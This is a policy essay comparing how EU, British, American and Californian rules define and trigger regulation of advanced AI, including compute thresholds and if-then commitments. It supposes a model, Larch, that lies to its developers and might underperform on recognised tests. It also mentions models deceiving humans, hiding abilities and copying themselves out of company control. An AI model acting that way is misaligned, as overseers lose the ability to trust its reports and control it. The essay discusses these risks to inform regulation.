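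A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duty under the European Union's AI Act to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for risks that are not on the list. They decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, preferably in terms of capabilities they can measure, and agree not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that limit.

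A European regulator can therefore act on a danger that no legislator anticipated, once somebody has identified it. But the companies set most of the limits themselves. A company that considers loss of control very unlikely can set a generous limit, and the regulator would have to show that the limit was unreasonable.

### A system that could defeat the authorities

The British bill on superintelligence, which Alex Sobel introduced, defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. The draft behind the bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same words from Sobel's bill.

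This definition writes a named outcome into law. Prosecutors would have to prove that a system could defeat the police, but they would not have to explain how. No one can test that safely, because a system that passed the test would have defeated the police, and a failure would prove little about a better system.

The definition also doesn't require the system to be cleverer than people, so it could include a narrow cyberweapon of the kind Dubber and Lazar fear, if the weapon could shut down police and military networks. The ban binds the Crown, so British intelligence might be unable to build such a weapon either. Banning these weapons may be wise, but it is a different policy from banning superintelligence. Sobel's earlier amendment, which ControlAI quotes, also defined its target by outcome. It covered systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and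 "upend international stability". Judges would find the last phrase very hard to apply, since diplomats rarely agree on what is destabilising.

The draft bill relies heavily on "precursors", things people can observe now that might lead to superintelligence, because nobody can observe the outcome in advance. It would require the government to monitor computing power and large suppliers to keep a register of their customers. It lists four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. The draft also makes it a crime to work intentionally on automating AI research.

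The rules on skills would be much easier to apply than the definition of superintelligence, but they would cover a wide range of work. Under the draft, facilitating the development of a superintelligence includes any activity designed to materially improve one of the four skills. Suppose a small firm makes an AI agent that runs online shops, and the new version earns enough by itself to rent its own servers and hire contractors. Read literally, the draft would make this work a crime punishable by up to life in prison, and good intentions would be no defense. A prosecutor would probably not charge the firm, but the firm would have to rely on the prosecutor's judgment and couldn't be sure what the law allows.

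One clause comes close to meeting the sceptic's demand for a mechanism. Before the minister can prescribe precautions for AI developers, he must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" that describes the threats the precautions address, how each precaution reduces them, and the evidence that the rules go no further than necessary. He must review it at least every six months. However, the pathways he has to describe run only from a company's activities to an improvement in a precursor skill, and nobody has to describe how that skill would lead to the catastrophe.

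### A system that outperforms people

The American bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar uses human ability as the threshold for banning AI systems, and that threshold rose between the bill's announcement and its introduction. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. Three weeks later, according to the announcement reproduced by the Orlando Advocate, the ban covered only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. This part of the ban would therefore not apply to a system that only matches human performance.

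Testers could measure performance, which is an advantage over the British definition, but they would first have to choose which domains to test and which humans to compare the model with. Suppose they used 100 tasks, and a model beat a typical adult at 80 of them and the best specialist at 30. It would be a superintelligence by the first standard and fall well short by the second. The choice of tasks would matter as much, because a model might do very well on exams and badly at running a project for six months.

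The bill's second test covers systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. It also defines systems by outcome, and has the same problem of proof as the British definition.

Like the British draft, the American bill bans precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The six include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call adds a system's abilities to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

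Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the leading models already in use. It cites the sponsors' own announcement that today's AI can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. It also cites METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

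A press release doesn't bind a court, which might hold that a model "automates" research only when it can do the whole job. It might also find that doubling the speed of progress does not "greatly" accelerate research. But Reason is right that a company couldn't tell beforehand how a court would rule, and people who act recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years. If the six traits are only examples, the words "could lead to" would be even vaguer. Almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence, and a judge would have to imagine how, much as judges had to imagine typical crimes before *Johnson*.

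Some of this breadth may be deliberate. In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on that subject would be a priority in the new Congress. Such a bill would at least concern an activity that companies can recognise in their own work. According to Reason, the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, so a shorter bill would first have to define the term.

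### Counting operations

A legislature can also avoid judging what a model can do and regulate how much computation went into training it. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of word fragments in its training data. The computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each fragment, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model afterwards.

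A company can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, so it knows whether the rule will apply. A regulator can check the figure against the company's use of chips. The model can't change the figure by hiding its abilities in a test, which is a considerable advantage if deception is part of what people fear.

But computation is a poor measure of danger. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion fragments of text, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most tests, with less than a tenth of the computation.

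The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Sanders and Casar bill sets its general threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above that threshold until a new federal department had enough staff and had made its rules. Llama 3.1 is above it, so a hospital that adapts the model would apparently have to stop, even though the model is more than two years old and anyone can download it. DeepSeek's V3 is below the threshold. The European Union also uses 10²⁵, but it only imposes extra duties on developers of models above the threshold, and a developer can argue that those duties shouldn't apply to its model.

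The head of the proposed American department would adjust the threshold every year. This could exclude older models, but it would not solve the main problem, which is that developers can improve a model in ways that a simple count of its training computation doesn't fully capture. They can train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model do more computation while it works on a question. In 2024 Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between computation and risk was too unstable for fixed thresholds to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler were more favourable, but wanted thresholds used only as a first filter, to select models for closer study. That seems the best use for them, because requiring a test of Llama 3.1 would do much less harm than banning it.

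### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, the developer will have particular safeguards in place before going further. Nobody has to predict when the ability will arrive or prove that it will. Companies have mostly made these promises voluntarily, and their record so far is mixed.

Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In May 2025 it put stricter protections around Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not.

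OpenAI's policy has two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical". On 1 September 2026 the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model, but limited the most powerful hacking functions to a small group. The policy may have worked as intended, since the measurement led to a restriction, but OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the process and decided that the restriction was good enough. The policy was also already in force in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

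Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set one of its limits for AI research at roughly two years' worth of progress in a single year, based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024. METR's estimate of November 2026 was about twice the rate in an earlier period. People could reasonably disagree about whether this meant the company had reached its limit, because METR's comparison period was later than Anthropic's, and METR measured performance on tasks, while Anthropic's limit concerned the effective computation behind a model.

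SB 53 gives these promises some legal force, because a large developer in California can be fined for breaking its published policy. The developer may still change the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A stronger law would set the thresholds and safeguards itself and require independent measurement of the abilities. Each threshold would then need a specified mechanism, or at least an ability that most experts agree is dangerous.

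### One model under all of these rules

Larch is a hypothetical model that a large Californian company with a laboratory in London trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It is better than almost any human at finding flaws in software and can exploit them without help. It writes most of the code for its successor, though engineers approve each stage. In one ordinary test, it lied to its developers about breaking a rule. It has never hurt anyone, and nobody can say how it would cause a catastrophe.

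The company could release Larch in California after publishing its risk assessment. It would probably have to report the lie only if the lie showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the European code, it would have to test Larch for hacking and loss of control, and could release it if the results stayed within the company's own limits.

In Britain, Larch probably wouldn't count as a superintelligence under Sobel's bill, because nobody could show that it would defeat the police. The London laboratory could still have committed a crime by deliberately improving Larch's hacking skills. Using Larch to write code might be legal, because the draft exempts automated research if a person approves the aims and methods before each stage. The American bill would very likely ban Larch for hacking, for deceiving humans and perhaps for speeding up research, even if it was worse than people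 in most other domains.

Suppose the company trains a much smaller model on Larch's answers, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the smaller model learns to hack nearly as well. Any rule that counts only the operations used in a model's own training might not cover it, but the bans on precursors still would. If Larch instead learned to perform badly whenever it recognised a test, those bans and the company's own if-then policy might fail, while the computing threshold would still work.

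| Trigger | Can it bind before harm? | Can a company check it in advance? | Harmless systems it may catch | Dangerous systems it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of harms | Yes, but mostly to require disclosure | Partly | Few | Those whose danger is not on the list |
| Power to defeat the authorities | Yes, in principle | No | Few, if courts read it narrowly | Any whose power nobody can prove |
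| Better than people in most domains | Yes | Yes, once officials choose the tasks | Safe and very capable systems | Narrow ones, such as cyberweapons |
| Precursor abilities | Yes | Mostly | Shop agents, security tools | Those that hide their abilities |
| Training computation | Yes | Yes | Large, older models | Small, efficient ones |
| If-then commitment | Yes, if the company keeps it | Yes, for abilities it measures | Few | Those with abilities nobody measures |

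Combining triggers would help, since a model that doesn't meet one may meet another. A legislature could use computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which safeguards to require. The proposed ban fits less well into such a system, because any combination of triggers that reliably covered a superintelligence would currently cover many other models too.

### Duties that need no scenario

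American aviation shows how reporting can work without a specified catastrophe. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance to descend and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 the government set up a confidential system through which pilots could report such errors without having to predict how the next crash would happen, and usually without being penalized for honest mistakes.

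Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* describes a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for a similar duty on AI companies to report serious incidents. ControlAI's draft would also reduce the legal risk for companies that report accidents, provided they had taken the prescribed precautions. This protection matters more under a broad criminal law, because a laboratory that might be prosecuted for a surprising result has a strong reason not to record it.

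A reporting duty still needs a definition of an incident, but legislators can make it broad, because wrongly including an event means some extra paperwork for a company rather than the loss of its product. Under the European code, companies must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if nobody has been injured. These breaches include cases where a model copies itself out of the company's control.

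SB 53 protects certain employees who report a danger to the public, but they must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial". An engineer who had seen a model copy itself would probably qualify. One who thought humanity was likely to lose control of AI, but couldn't say how, might not, unless the company had also broken the law. A legislature that took unspecific fears seriously could protect the report even if the employee couldn't explain the danger.

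Audits are harder because there are no agreed standards for the safety of a superintelligence, as there are for a company's accounts. An auditor can check that a company did the tests it promised, but not that they were the right tests. ControlAI's draft would partly remedy this by letting government inspectors test a system without the company watching or keeping the results, so that the company couldn't train the system to pass. Such testing would help less against a system that recognised the test by itself.

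Legislators seem to accept these duties more readily than bans. California and New York both considered prohibiting the release of unreasonably risky models, but enacted disclosure and reporting requirements instead. Neither case isolates the effect of vagueness, because the bills named particular harms and the AI industry lobbied hard against the costs. But a legislator who is unsure about the danger can more easily vote for a reporting duty than for a permanent ban, because he can support the duty without deciding whether the fear is right.

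Emergency powers need no scenario either, and they can interrupt a company's work at once. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants the British government to be able to direct AI companies and restrict access to their models during a crisis. The Sanders and Casar bill would let officials order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Powers this wide could easily do the damage that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. ControlAI's draft limits each order to six months, and the minister can renew it only after giving Parliament his reasons. He could act against a company that had broken no law, but he would have to cite evidence that one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of a skill that was listed or later specified.
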